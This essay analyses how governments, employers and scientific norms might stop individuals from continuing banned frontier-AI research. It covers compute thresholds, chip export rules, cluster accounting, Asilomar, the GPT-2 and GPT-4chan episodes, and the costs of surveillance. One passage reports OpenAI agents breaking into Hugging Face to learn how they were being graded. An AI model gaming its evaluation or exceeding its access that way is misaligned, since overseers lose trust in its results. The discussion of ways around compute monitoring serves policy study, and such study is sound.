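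Cloud companies objected strongly. They complained that the checks would be expensive and that skilled attackers would get through with fake identities, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The second point matters less for the engineer, who doesn't have a state hacking group's practice with false papers and would commit a further offence, one that is easy to prove, by using them.

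The public comment period closed on 29 April 2024, and the bureau seems to have neither finished the rule nor formally withdrawn it. In spring 2026, Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still listed the end of the consultation as the latest step. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, also described the rule as proposed. The duty to report AI training rested on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

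Customer checks have since returned in rules about China. In January 2026 the bureau began reviewing exports of certain advanced chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the exporter must show safeguards on remote use, including customer checks. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that the exporter must describe the buyer's procedures for keeping out military and weapons users, and list any remote users in certain countries.

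The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, planned to renew his call on 8 December for a law requiring cloud companies to screen customers who develop AI and report suspicious behaviour. Microsoft, one of the largest cloud companies, would itself have to comply. The stated aim is again to hinder America's rivals, but unlike the 2024 proposal, a law that covered every customer who develops AI would also apply to an American working alone.

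### The chip rule of November 2026

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not import the best American chips could often rent them in another country. The chips stayed there, and only the results crossed the border. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over a network did not count as an export.

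A rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. According to the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop people from using data centres in third countries to get around existing limits on chip exports. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports or passes on advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, another country under an American arms embargo, or Macau.

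The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by dividing a customer's work among several sites. Operators that already supplied more than the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future exports.

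None of this is aimed at individuals. The duty falls on chip suppliers, the customers it covers are companies, and the limit is nearly fifty times the engineer's sixteen chips. An American or European who rented a thousand H100s to continue forbidden research would not trigger the duty either, because it depends on where the customer is headquartered, not on what the customer does.

The rule still matters as a precedent for stopping lone researchers, because it treats remote computing power as something a government can license. It also gives operators a reason to find out who is behind each large account and how much computing power the account uses. A regulator enforcing a shutdown would need the same information about more customers and much smaller amounts of computing power. The rule also formally abolished most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including its controls on exporting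 model weights. The government had already declined to enforce those controls, but their removal leaves one less restriction on an employee who takes a model abroad.

### Compute thresholds and their weakness

A rule about compute needs a threshold above which training runs are covered. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses 10²⁶. Developers can estimate training compute before they start, when there is not yet a model whose capabilities anyone could test. Part of the appeal of a high threshold is that it also leaves small developers alone.

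The weakness is that compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026). Many took "considerably less". A regulator who looked only for training runs above California's threshold would have missed them.

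The same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish commented on what this meant for regulation. The Chinese technology site IT之家 summarised his comments in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute it takes to train Claude models, an easy mistake because companies keep such figures secret. McCandlish said that the rules had not covered the Hugging Face incident because they relied only on a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs. Anthropic had described that threshold as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

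In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) called the figures "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on checking compute. One such plan would let researchers publish better methods, assuming governments monitored every cluster large enough to exploit them. The less compute a frontier model takes, the sooner an unmonitored cluster will be large enough to train one. Another user replied that Kaplan had described only most models, so the largest may well have exceeded 10²⁶. The correction is fair, but it offers little reassurance if the models that used less compute are nearly as capable.

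The engineer would fall far below both thresholds. At the speed assumed for the draft agreement, sixteen H100s would take about twenty years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP and two hundred to perform 10²⁶. A regulator could lower the threshold enough to affect individuals, but it would then also cover universities, start-ups and hobbyists, and most of the privacy argument for controlling compute would no longer hold. Thresholds suit compute governance because they concentrate on large developers, which also makes them nearly useless for finding one person.

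### The employee with a company cluster

Controls on compute are more promising against an employee who secretly continues the work on an institution's machines. The institution knows where its hardware is and is entitled to know how staff use it.

Large clusters normally run a scheduler, a program that queues jobs and assigns chips to them. It records who submitted each job, when it ran and how many chips it used. After a shutdown, an employer can look for jobs that still use the closed project's code or data, and for people whose use has grown without an obvious reason. Quotas limit how many chip-hours each person or team may use before asking for more. Approval rules require someone else to agree to a large job before it starts. Sastry and colleagues propose a stronger rule for risky training runs, which would require several parties to consent before the run can start.

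A job record shows how much computing someone did but doesn't prove what it was for. An employee with a legitimate project might run a forbidden experiment under that project's name, and only a colleague or a reviewer who read the code would notice. Logs of code changes and experimental results help because an investigator can compare them with the employee's assigned work.

Tracking total computing use is far too coarse to catch small research projects. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre lists what its chips did and shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a large forbidden run. If the owner of a cluster of 1,000 H100s can account for 700,000 of its 720,000 chip-hours in a thirty-day month, the missing 20,000 could supply at most 7 × 10²² FLOP. This is less than a hundredth of the EU threshold, so an inspector concerned with frontier models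 could be satisfied. But it is enough for about seventy projects of 10²¹ FLOP each, and about half of the methods in two well-known models were developed with less than 10²¹ FLOP.

At a frontier company the discrepancy would be smaller still. Sixteen H100s running for a whole quarter use about 35,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $90,000 at an assumed price of $2.50 an hour. That is less than 0.001 per cent of what Anthropic spent in the third quarter. No finance department would spot it, so the employer needs records of each user's chip use.

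AI agents now start many experiments themselves, so an employer has to be able to trace each job to the person who instructed the agent. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes figures on how the company divides its compute and how well it oversees its agents. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to its own risk teams'. The published figures describe the company as a whole, but evaluators with that access could check whether a project that was shut down had actually stopped.

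### Ideas have to be tested at scale

None of these controls would reliably find an engineer with sixteen chips at home. Supporters of compute governance can reply that the controls do not need to, because an idea about training frontier models has little effect until somebody tests it at scale, which requires a cluster that governments can monitor.

Besides the ideas that disappoint at scale, some good ones look poor in small tests. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses methods that help little, or even do harm, in small training runs and become valuable only in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, a design that activates only part of a network for each word might save 10% of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but make a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. One H100 could complete the smaller run in little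 more than a day. An engineer limited to runs of that size would see only the small gain and might well abandon the idea.

Compute also limits how many ideas a person can try. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research to AI once the growth in research compute is taken into account, compared with METR's earlier estimate of 80%. He concludes that this favours rules that restrict research compute. In one formula he uses, progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. If the engineer and some AI assistants had a hundredth of a company's labour and a ten-thousandth of its research compute, they would progress at about one eight-hundredth of its speed. Ten times as much labour on the same chips would make them only about three and a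 half times faster. However, the formula describes large companies and may not hold for someone with two servers.

The reply is convincing for a person who wants to build a frontier model alone. It is weaker for someone who publishes a promising method and leaves the testing to others, since a single large cluster outside the agreement would be enough to test it. The reply will also weaken over time if algorithmic progress continues, because sixteen chips will eventually be enough to train a model as capable as today's frontier models.

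## The case for relying on scientists' own norms

Controls on chips do little to stop someone who only wants to publish a better method. Other researchers may do more, because they would read the method, test it and judge its author. A professional norm is a rule that members of a field expect each other to follow whether or not the law requires it. Supporters of relying on norms think colleagues can discourage most forbidden work before any inspector hears of it.

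### Why colleagues might succeed

Most researchers want to do lawful work that people they respect will admire, and their careers depend heavily on those people. Students learn from their supervisors what a decent scientist doesn't do. Later, other specialists review their papers and grant applications, and employers ask former colleagues about them before hiring. A researcher known for forbidden work could lose the chance to publish, win grants and get hired, even if the police never got involved.

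Colleagues also understand the work. If a researcher ran a forbidden experiment under an innocent name, the job record would not reveal it, but a colleague who read the code might recognise it in an afternoon.

Norms can also change what a person believes. A respected colleague with a good argument might convince a researcher that a shutdown order is right, while the threat of prison only gives them a reason to obey it. Relying on norms hardly intrudes on privacy, and scientists can agree to stop a line of research in months, long before governments could ratify a treaty.

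### The pause on recombinant DNA

The usual example is research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, often so that bacteria will copy it. In the early 1970s the American biochemist Paul Berg planned to join DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents to DNA that could enter a common gut bacterium. Colleagues objected, and Berg postponed the experiment.

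In April 1974 Berg led a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* lists the committee's three proposals: a temporary halt to the most dangerous experiments, an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to draft guidelines, and a conference. All three went ahead. In July the Academy committee published a request that scientists everywhere put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new toxin genes or new resistance to antibiotics. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

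The conference was held at Asilomar, California, on 24–27 February 1975 (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*). Participants agreed that most recombinant DNA work should resume with safeguards. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* matched types of experiment to four levels of containment. At the lowest level, staff wore laboratory coats and did not eat, drink or smoke in the laboratory. The highest level required air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of the exhaust air, and the use of bacteria and viruses that could grow only in the laboratory.

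A short list of experiments remained off limits: copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying DNA containing toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make harmful products. Anyone working in the laboratory could tell whether a colleague had broken these rules.

The statement had no legal force and only urged individual scientists to follow it until their countries had codes of practice. The United States had none until June 1976, when the NIH issued guidelines that its grant holders had to follow. A biologist who ignored them now risked losing the laboratory's funding as well as colleagues' respect.

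University laboratories seem to have kept to the original pause almost without exception, for fairly clear reasons. The leaders of the field who asked for it were giving up experiments of their own. It covered a few kinds of work and lasted about seven months. Scientists could expect to resume, and the participants at Asilomar agreed to share safer strains of bacteria with everyone who wanted them. A biologist who broke the pause could have lost a career to avoid a short delay.

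Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was building a secret biological weapons programme, and its scientists continued their recombinant DNA research. Western scientists had little influence over them because the Soviet government wanted the work and kept it out of the journals.

In January 2012, influenza researchers also voluntarily paused work on making the H5N1 bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals. They had planned to stop for 60 days but stopped for about a year. The US government went further in 2014 and suspended its funding for some research of this type until 2017.

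Sceptics reply that both fields were small and relied largely on public money. In 1974 only a few laboratories could do the experiments that worried Berg, and a handful of agencies paid for most of them. The size of the AI field may be a lesser problem, since many of the people who contribute to leading models, estimated earlier at about 5,000, know each other. Funding is a bigger problem because no agency pays for most frontier AI research, so none can attach a condition to everyone's grant. Companies could impose similar conditions on their staff, but they compete with each other and profit from the work that a norm would forbid. Researchers would also need much more patience for a ban that may last decades than for the seven-month pause.

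### Three students and GPT-2

The first widely discussed case of restraint over a language model came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time, and withheld the full version for fear of misuse. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, called the decision unusual in a field that normally shared its models. Academic language researchers reacted mostly negatively, and some accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. So OpenAI was trying to start a norm that many of its peers did not want.

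Connor Leahy, then a student in Germany, trained a model the same size as GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and planned to release it. He changed his mind after other people argued with him. In *Addendum*, a follow-up post, Leahy thanked everyone who had helped him reach the decision and admitted that he had acted rashly. His model was also much weaker than he had thought. OpenAI helped him compare the two models, and on one standard test GPT-2 had a perplexity of about 19, while his model had about 44. On another test, the scores were 9 and 109.

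Leahy still did not release the model. He believed that he had found its faults and could easily fix them, and that someone else could save computing costs by starting from it. Releasing it would also have undermined his message. Supporters of norms could hardly hope for a better example of persuasion, because Leahy had the trained model, no employer or regulator had forbidden him to publish it, and he was "very tempted" to go on improving it.

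Two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, reached the opposite conclusion a few months later. *OpenGPT-2*, written with colleagues, reports that they copied the model with no previous experience in language modelling and published the copy's parameters. They estimated the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing. Google provided the computing power, though they noted that this did not mean it endorsed their views. On most tests the copy performed about as well as the original.

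The students had serious reasons. Withholding a model works only if it is hard to reproduce, and they had found that many others could reproduce this one. They also thought such models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text. Two Brown professors co-wrote the post, so the students were hardly defying their own community. They and their supervisors disagreed with OpenAI about what responsible researchers should do.

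One refusal to hold back made Leahy's restraint almost irrelevant, because anybody could then download a copy. Suppose, to use invented figures, that twenty groups can reproduce a model and each has a 95% chance of respecting a norm against publishing it. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them publishes is only about 36%. Like a ban that some people evade, norms are better at slowing a line of research than at keeping a finished model private.

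OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019. By 2024, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), anyone could train a model of that class from scratch for around $20. The Brown estimate was 2,500 times higher, so even perfect restraint among researchers in 2019 would have delayed the spread of such models by only a few years.

### GPT-4chan and the norms on release since then

Leahy went on to co-found EleutherAI, a group that built language models and gave them away. In 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher used one of them, GPT-J, for a project that many AI researchers found indefensible. As AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank* explains, he trained it further on more than three years of posts from a section of the message board 4chan that was notorious for racism and other hatred. He then let the resulting model, GPT-4chan, write tens of thousands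 of posts there without telling readers that they came from a machine.

Kilcher also put the model on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Fortune (2022) reported that users had downloaded it more than 1,000 times before Hugging Face restricted access. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote that it would probably have tried to discourage the experiment if Kilcher had asked first. Kilcher challenged a critic to name one concrete instance of harm.

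Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University organised a public letter condemning how Kilcher had used the model, and 360 people had signed it by 5 July, including some of the best-known researchers in the field. The signatories accepted that someone might have a good reason to train a model on hateful text, such as detecting it, but said that Kilcher's actions "deserve censure". They also conceded that AI researchers had no shared norms on developing and deploying such models responsibly. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* called it excessive for so many people to sign a letter against one independent researcher.

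The condemnation may have discouraged imitators, though nobody can measure that. It came too late to prevent the posts or the downloads, and the company that hosted the model did more to limit its spread than the signatories could. Kilcher also had his own audience and was chief technology officer of the company DeepJudge, so he did not depend on academic approval the way a doctoral student does.

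Agreement about releasing models has hardly improved since then. Leading companies now usually keep the parameters of their best models private, for both commercial and safety reasons, while others publish theirs. In July 2026, 235 companies signed a letter in defence of open-weight models, which Willison (2026) describes in *Open letters about AI development*. They argued that outsiders can find and fix weaknesses in a model they can examine. OpenAI, which had withheld GPT-2 seven years earlier, signed later. Anthropic did not sign and warned about misuse in cyberattacks and biological attacks, but said it had never called for a ban on open-weight models. A lone researcher who published a powerful model today could find respectable companies on both sides of the question.

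### Do AI researchers agree on what should be off limits?

A norm against dangerous AI research would require AI researchers to agree roughly on which research is too dangerous. They increasingly agree that there is something to worry about. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. But slowing and stopping are very different policies, and agreeing on either would not settle which experiments an engineer should avoid.

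*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent survey, found calmer views among 4,260 researchers, 77% of whom worked in universities or research organisations. About 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks or balanced them, and only about 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry. Two thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the effects, which is a good foundation for a norm. Most also wanted advanced models to be open source, which would make it harder to keep dangerous ones out of private hands. Fewer than one in ten of those invited took part, and opinion may have moved a good deal since they answered in the summer of 2024, long before the incidents of 2026.

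The disagreement is clearer in interviews. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Yet they were divided on "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if crossed.

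Part of the difficulty is deciding which research to prohibit. One forecaster said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. It is unclear whether a ban on self-improving AI would cover a program that tunes the settings of a training run. A ban on AI that passes a particular test is easy to apply, but a model might pass and be harmless. Biologists at Asilomar could at least set a numerical limit of ten litres of culture. Scher leaves open which AI research a treaty should forbid, and Scher and colleagues propose a permanent office to answer researchers' questions about what is covered.

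Almost all of the 25 people interviewed favoured more transparency, such as requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research. That suggests a more modest norm against hiding certain work, which researchers could adopt without first agreeing on what to ban. A lone researcher who has to work in secret would break this norm, though the interviewees were mostly thinking of companies.

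Public statements have attracted more support by being less specific. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. But the statement concerns a final product, so an engineer who has found a way to make training 20% cheaper could sign it sincerely and continue that work.

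*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of July 2026, does not ask anyone to slow down yet. On the day of publication, its signatories included nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff, about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, according to a count reported in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Senior people were overrepresented, and their opinions matter more to their colleagues than these percentages suggest. However, The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories disagree with each other. One OpenAI employee who signed wrote that the world might soon want an indefinite ban on AI development, while another opposed stopping at all.

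Researchers have come closer to rejecting a limit outright on a narrower question, whether to build AI that has experiences of its own. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked researchers to rate their agreement with several positions on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2. The average was −0.91 for a government ban, −0.70 for the idea that developers should never build such systems, and 0.79 for safeguards now. This concerns a different danger, but it fits the preference for precautions over prohibitions that many of the researchers interviewed in 2025 also expressed.

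### Someone who needs no grant, journal or job

Even a norm that everyone else accepted would have less power over the engineer who has left a leading company with savings. The engineer has no job or grant to lose, and the usual sanctions for research misconduct, such as a bar on public funding, would not matter either. Reviewers can keep a paper out of a journal, but Leahy and the Brown group both announced their work in blog posts, and other people could judge it by trying the model or the code.

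Reputation influences researchers more than salary does, because people who no longer need a salary may still want admiration, but they can choose whose admiration they want. Someone who thinks a ban is foolish probably has friends who agree, and publishing in defiance of it could make them a hero to those friends. He Jiankui went ahead with creating gene-edited babies in 2018 even though most of his field opposed it.

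Lone researchers may still need practical help from other people. The students at Brown relied on Google for computing power, and Kilcher relied on a website to distribute his model. If the staff of such companies shared a norm against helping with forbidden research, it would affect even researchers who didn't care what academics thought of them. Researchers would depend less on others if they bought their own chips and used an open-weight model as an assistant, and an AI assistant also has no friends in the profession to warn about the work.

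The influence of training and argument does not depend on grants or jobs. An engineer who spent ten years among people who took the dangers seriously may keep the same scruples after leaving. Former colleagues can still call and argue with the engineer, but only if they know about the work. Leahy's critics could change his mind because he had said publicly what he was doing, but a person who expects a ban to be enforced has good reason to keep the work secret.

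## The case against policing individual researchers

Someone who works in secret can escape both chip controls and colleagues' disapproval. Supporters of monitoring conclude that governments must look harder for such people. Others would leave them alone. Some think that one person can do little harm, some that a ban would leave the research to the least careful people, and some that the powers needed to enforce a ban are themselves too dangerous.

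### Is one person much of a threat?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change society about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish three steps: inventing an AI method, building products with it, and getting people to use those products. They think most of the risk comes from use. An engineer working at home who finds a better way to train models has only taken the first step.

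Narayanan and Kapoor accept in a follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), that criminals don't have to wait for banks and hospitals to reorganise themselves. Their argument about misuse therefore depends on whether defenders can keep up with attackers. One of their examples is phishing, in which fraudulent emails trick people into giving away passwords. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the purpose is marketing or fraud, so training a model to refuse is a poor defence. Mail filters, browser warnings and staff training work better. A mail filter also works whether the message came from a large company's model or from one that somebody trained at home, so it doesn't depend on finding that person. Against biological attacks, the equivalents include screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking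 dangerous materials. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach resilience, meaning society's capacity to deal with harm.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that defence may be the only lasting option. Training the best model of the day costs more and more, but matching any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper. A good gaming laptop can often do a task that needed a world-class computing cluster only a couple of years earlier. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year, until the small amount in ordinary soil mattered and inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land. She thinks export controls can limit who builds the largest clusters but are useless against someone with eight chips in a basement.

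Toner would treat the delay before a new capability becomes widely available as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time to strengthen defences. On this view, the large developers reach a dangerous capability first, and it spreads soon afterwards whether or not anyone works in secret. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and those that anyone can use at a few months at most. Stopping one engineer would therefore hardly change when the defences have to be ready.

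Kapoor and Narayanan do mention one way an individual could matter. If governments relied on keeping AI scarce, they warn, a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could undermine the whole approach. Supporters of a ban share this fear and want to prevent the breakthrough, while Kapoor and Narayanan would rather have defences that still work after it. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), expect control over development to become less feasible as developers multiply, but they would keep such control and add defences.

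Events in 2026 weakened part of this argument. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how the company was grading them in an evaluation, so the harm came from testing, before any customer had used the model. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they gave too little attention to dangers during development, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They still believe that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the break-in, and they want companies to be liable for their agents and to meet standards of internal governance. But those standards would not apply to an engineer working alone at home, who could pay damages only up to what they own.

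A more basic objection to resilience is that it only works if someone survives to recover. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* (2026), a LessWrong post, criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor, among others, for saying they do not dismiss human extinction and then treating it as "a rounding error in the policy discussion". But Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help settle the question. Until it does, they think the state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

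That is a fair principle for a liberal state, but some of their own proposals carry a risk if they are wrong. For example, they favour releasing open models while acknowledging that this might make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course, but changing course would not undo earlier releases.

### Would a ban make things worse?

In September 2023, campaigners were calling for a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Nora Belrose, a researcher at EleutherAI, argued against a pause in *AI pause will likely backfire*. She predicted that illegal laboratories would appear inside the countries that paused and use hardware abroad to avoid detection. She also expected the researchers who cared least about safety to join laboratories in countries that had not paused, perhaps by working remotely. People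 who took the danger seriously would presumably obey the pause, so the least careful researchers would be the ones continuing the work.

She is probably right about who would carry on, but a ban would also reduce their number. Suppose 1,000 people work on some line of research and 100 of them are careless. A ban stops all the careful ones and half of the careless ones. Everyone still working is careless, but there are now 50 careless people instead of 100. The ban increases the danger from careless researchers only if each becomes more than twice as dangerous. That could happen, because they would no longer have careful colleagues to point out their mistakes, but most would also have lost access to their employers' chips.

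Belrose also expected a pause to harm safety research. Researchers improve safety methods by testing them on capable models and fixing what goes wrong, and a pause would have limited them to models no stronger than GPT-4. She points to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when safety researchers had no general-purpose model to study and produced theories that she considers mostly useless or misleading. This objection is weaker today, since a halt would leave researchers with much stronger models than GPT-4. Under the kind of agreement Scher discusses, companies could also keep running their existing models.

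Another part of her objection still holds. Work on making models safer often makes them more capable too, so officials would have to approve safety projects one by one, and she expects this to slow safety work the way drug regulation slows medicine. A ban on new training methods would also apply to a lone researcher who needed one to test a safeguard.

Her third concern was a hardware overhang, in which better chips build up during a pause and allow a sudden jump in capability when it ends. At the rate she cites, a dollar buys twice as much computing every two and a half years, or sixteen times as much after ten. The money that buys sixteen H100s today would then buy the equivalent of 256. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues handles this better than the pauses Belrose had in mind, because it would also stop research on better AI chips and sets its limit in H100-equivalents.

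Belrose argued mainly against a pause that only some countries joined. In the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, one critic called such a pause a stop-gap that would make stronger international regulation possible. Belrose replied that calling it a stop-gap did not guarantee an international agreement, and asked whether the pause would be worse than nothing without one.

Many supporters of a ban now accept much of Belrose's reasoning about national measures. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, the campaign group ControlAI rejects a ban on new data centres in the United States alone because it would not stop anyone from developing superintelligence. The group wants an international prohibition that countries can verify. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some governments may be reckless enough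 to go ahead, and they call for strict monitoring and enforcement. These supporters would keep research from moving elsewhere by widening the ban, which gives governments more power. Belrose also opposes a global pause, because she fears that the institutions needed to enforce it could lead to permanent tyranny.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, has since argued in a reply to *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* that a pause would not end the pursuit of advanced AI, because everyone now knows that it is possible in principle. Even a worldwide ban might not solve this problem. Motivated people would look for other routes, perhaps including some designed to avoid detection. A reader noted that the data-centre moratorium proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders would also stop exports of American AI chips to countries without protective laws. That might discourage companies from moving abroad, but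 it would not stop an engineer from looking for a method that needs few chips.

The post's main defence of a pause is that it buys time to improve the situation. That seems right for a pause of a few years, since one person would probably take much longer than the industry to develop an entirely new approach to AI. Leicht's objection is stronger against a halt lasting decades.

### What would enforcement cost everyone else?

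Kapoor and Narayanan list three features of an extraordinary government intervention. It tries to prevent harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal process of making law. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification has to be. Monitoring every capable AI researcher would have the first two, though authorizing it through a treaty approved by an elected legislature would avoid the third.

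They also expect the restrictions to grow. As capable models become cheaper, a government that began by limiting what companies release might later control what researchers publish and whether they may move abroad. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of such measures to say in advance where they would stop. The request is reasonable, since the draft agreement already covers publishing and would let foreign officials track who employs former researchers.

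The United States had a similar experience with encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. The government restricted exports of encryption software because it feared that criminals would use it, and it opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive decisions later removed the restrictions, and online banking and shopping now depend on encryption. Congress took a narrower approach to bomb-making instructions. A 1995 bill would at first have made it a crime to post them on the internet, but the version that eventually passed applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. A similar law on AI research would punish fewer innocent people than a general ban, but it would not apply to a researcher who sincerely believed that the work was harmless.

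Surveillance would also affect many innocent people, even with a tool much better than the polygraph. Suppose a government screens the computers and accounts of 70,000 researchers, about as many as attend the top AI conferences, and ten of them are breaking a ban. If the screening catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else, it will catch about nine violators and flag about 700 innocent researchers.

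| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violators | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Everyone else | about 700 | about 69,290 | 69,990 |

Only about one in 79 of the people the government's screening flags has done anything wrong. Students and hobbyists would probably be overrepresented among the 700 wrongly flagged, because people who train models at home for fun look more like lone researchers than people with laboratory jobs do. The number wrongly flagged would grow if the government repeated the screening every year. If the errors were random, it would wrongly flag nearly 10% of honest researchers at least once in ten years.

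A real program might well perform worse. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool the software company Epic made to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. A screen for forbidden research would be even harder to test, because there is no large group of known violators to try it on.

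Investigators could reduce the false alarms by giving everyone the program flagged a second test before searching anyone's home. If that test were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, about eight violators and seven innocent people would still be flagged. In practice the mistakes would often coincide, because an unusual but legal project would look suspicious both times. A government could also screen only the 5,000 or so people who contribute to leading models. This would produce about 50 false alarms, but it would miss every violator outside that group.

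Supporters of chip controls think critics exaggerate how much surveillance their plans involve. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) defends a plan, which some readers had called Orwellian, to let the United States and China know where all the AI chips are. A register of chips reveals much less about people than a search of their computers. Yudkowsky and Soares also want to ban the research. In If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, they accept that something would be lost if nobody could privately own more than eight unmonitored H100s. They would rather risk setting the limit too low and holding up some interesting projects than risk setting it too high, which they think could kill everyone.

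Scher would have code-screening software within companies involve a human inspector only when it finds a possible violation. Scher also notes that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people, a difference that will matter more as those systems do more of the research. Whistleblowing is even less intrusive, because investigators have no reason to look at anyone until someone with inside knowledge comes forward.

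These replies largely answer the objection for now. But if dangerous work comes to need fewer chips and less expertise, governments will have to accept more violations or watch more people, as in Toner's uranium example.

### If one person could build a dangerous system

Narayanan and Kapoor would have the most to give up. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) said that their framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take that possibility seriously and are testing whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers firmly rejected the first papers the agents wrote, and the group plans to repeat the test regularly with newer models.

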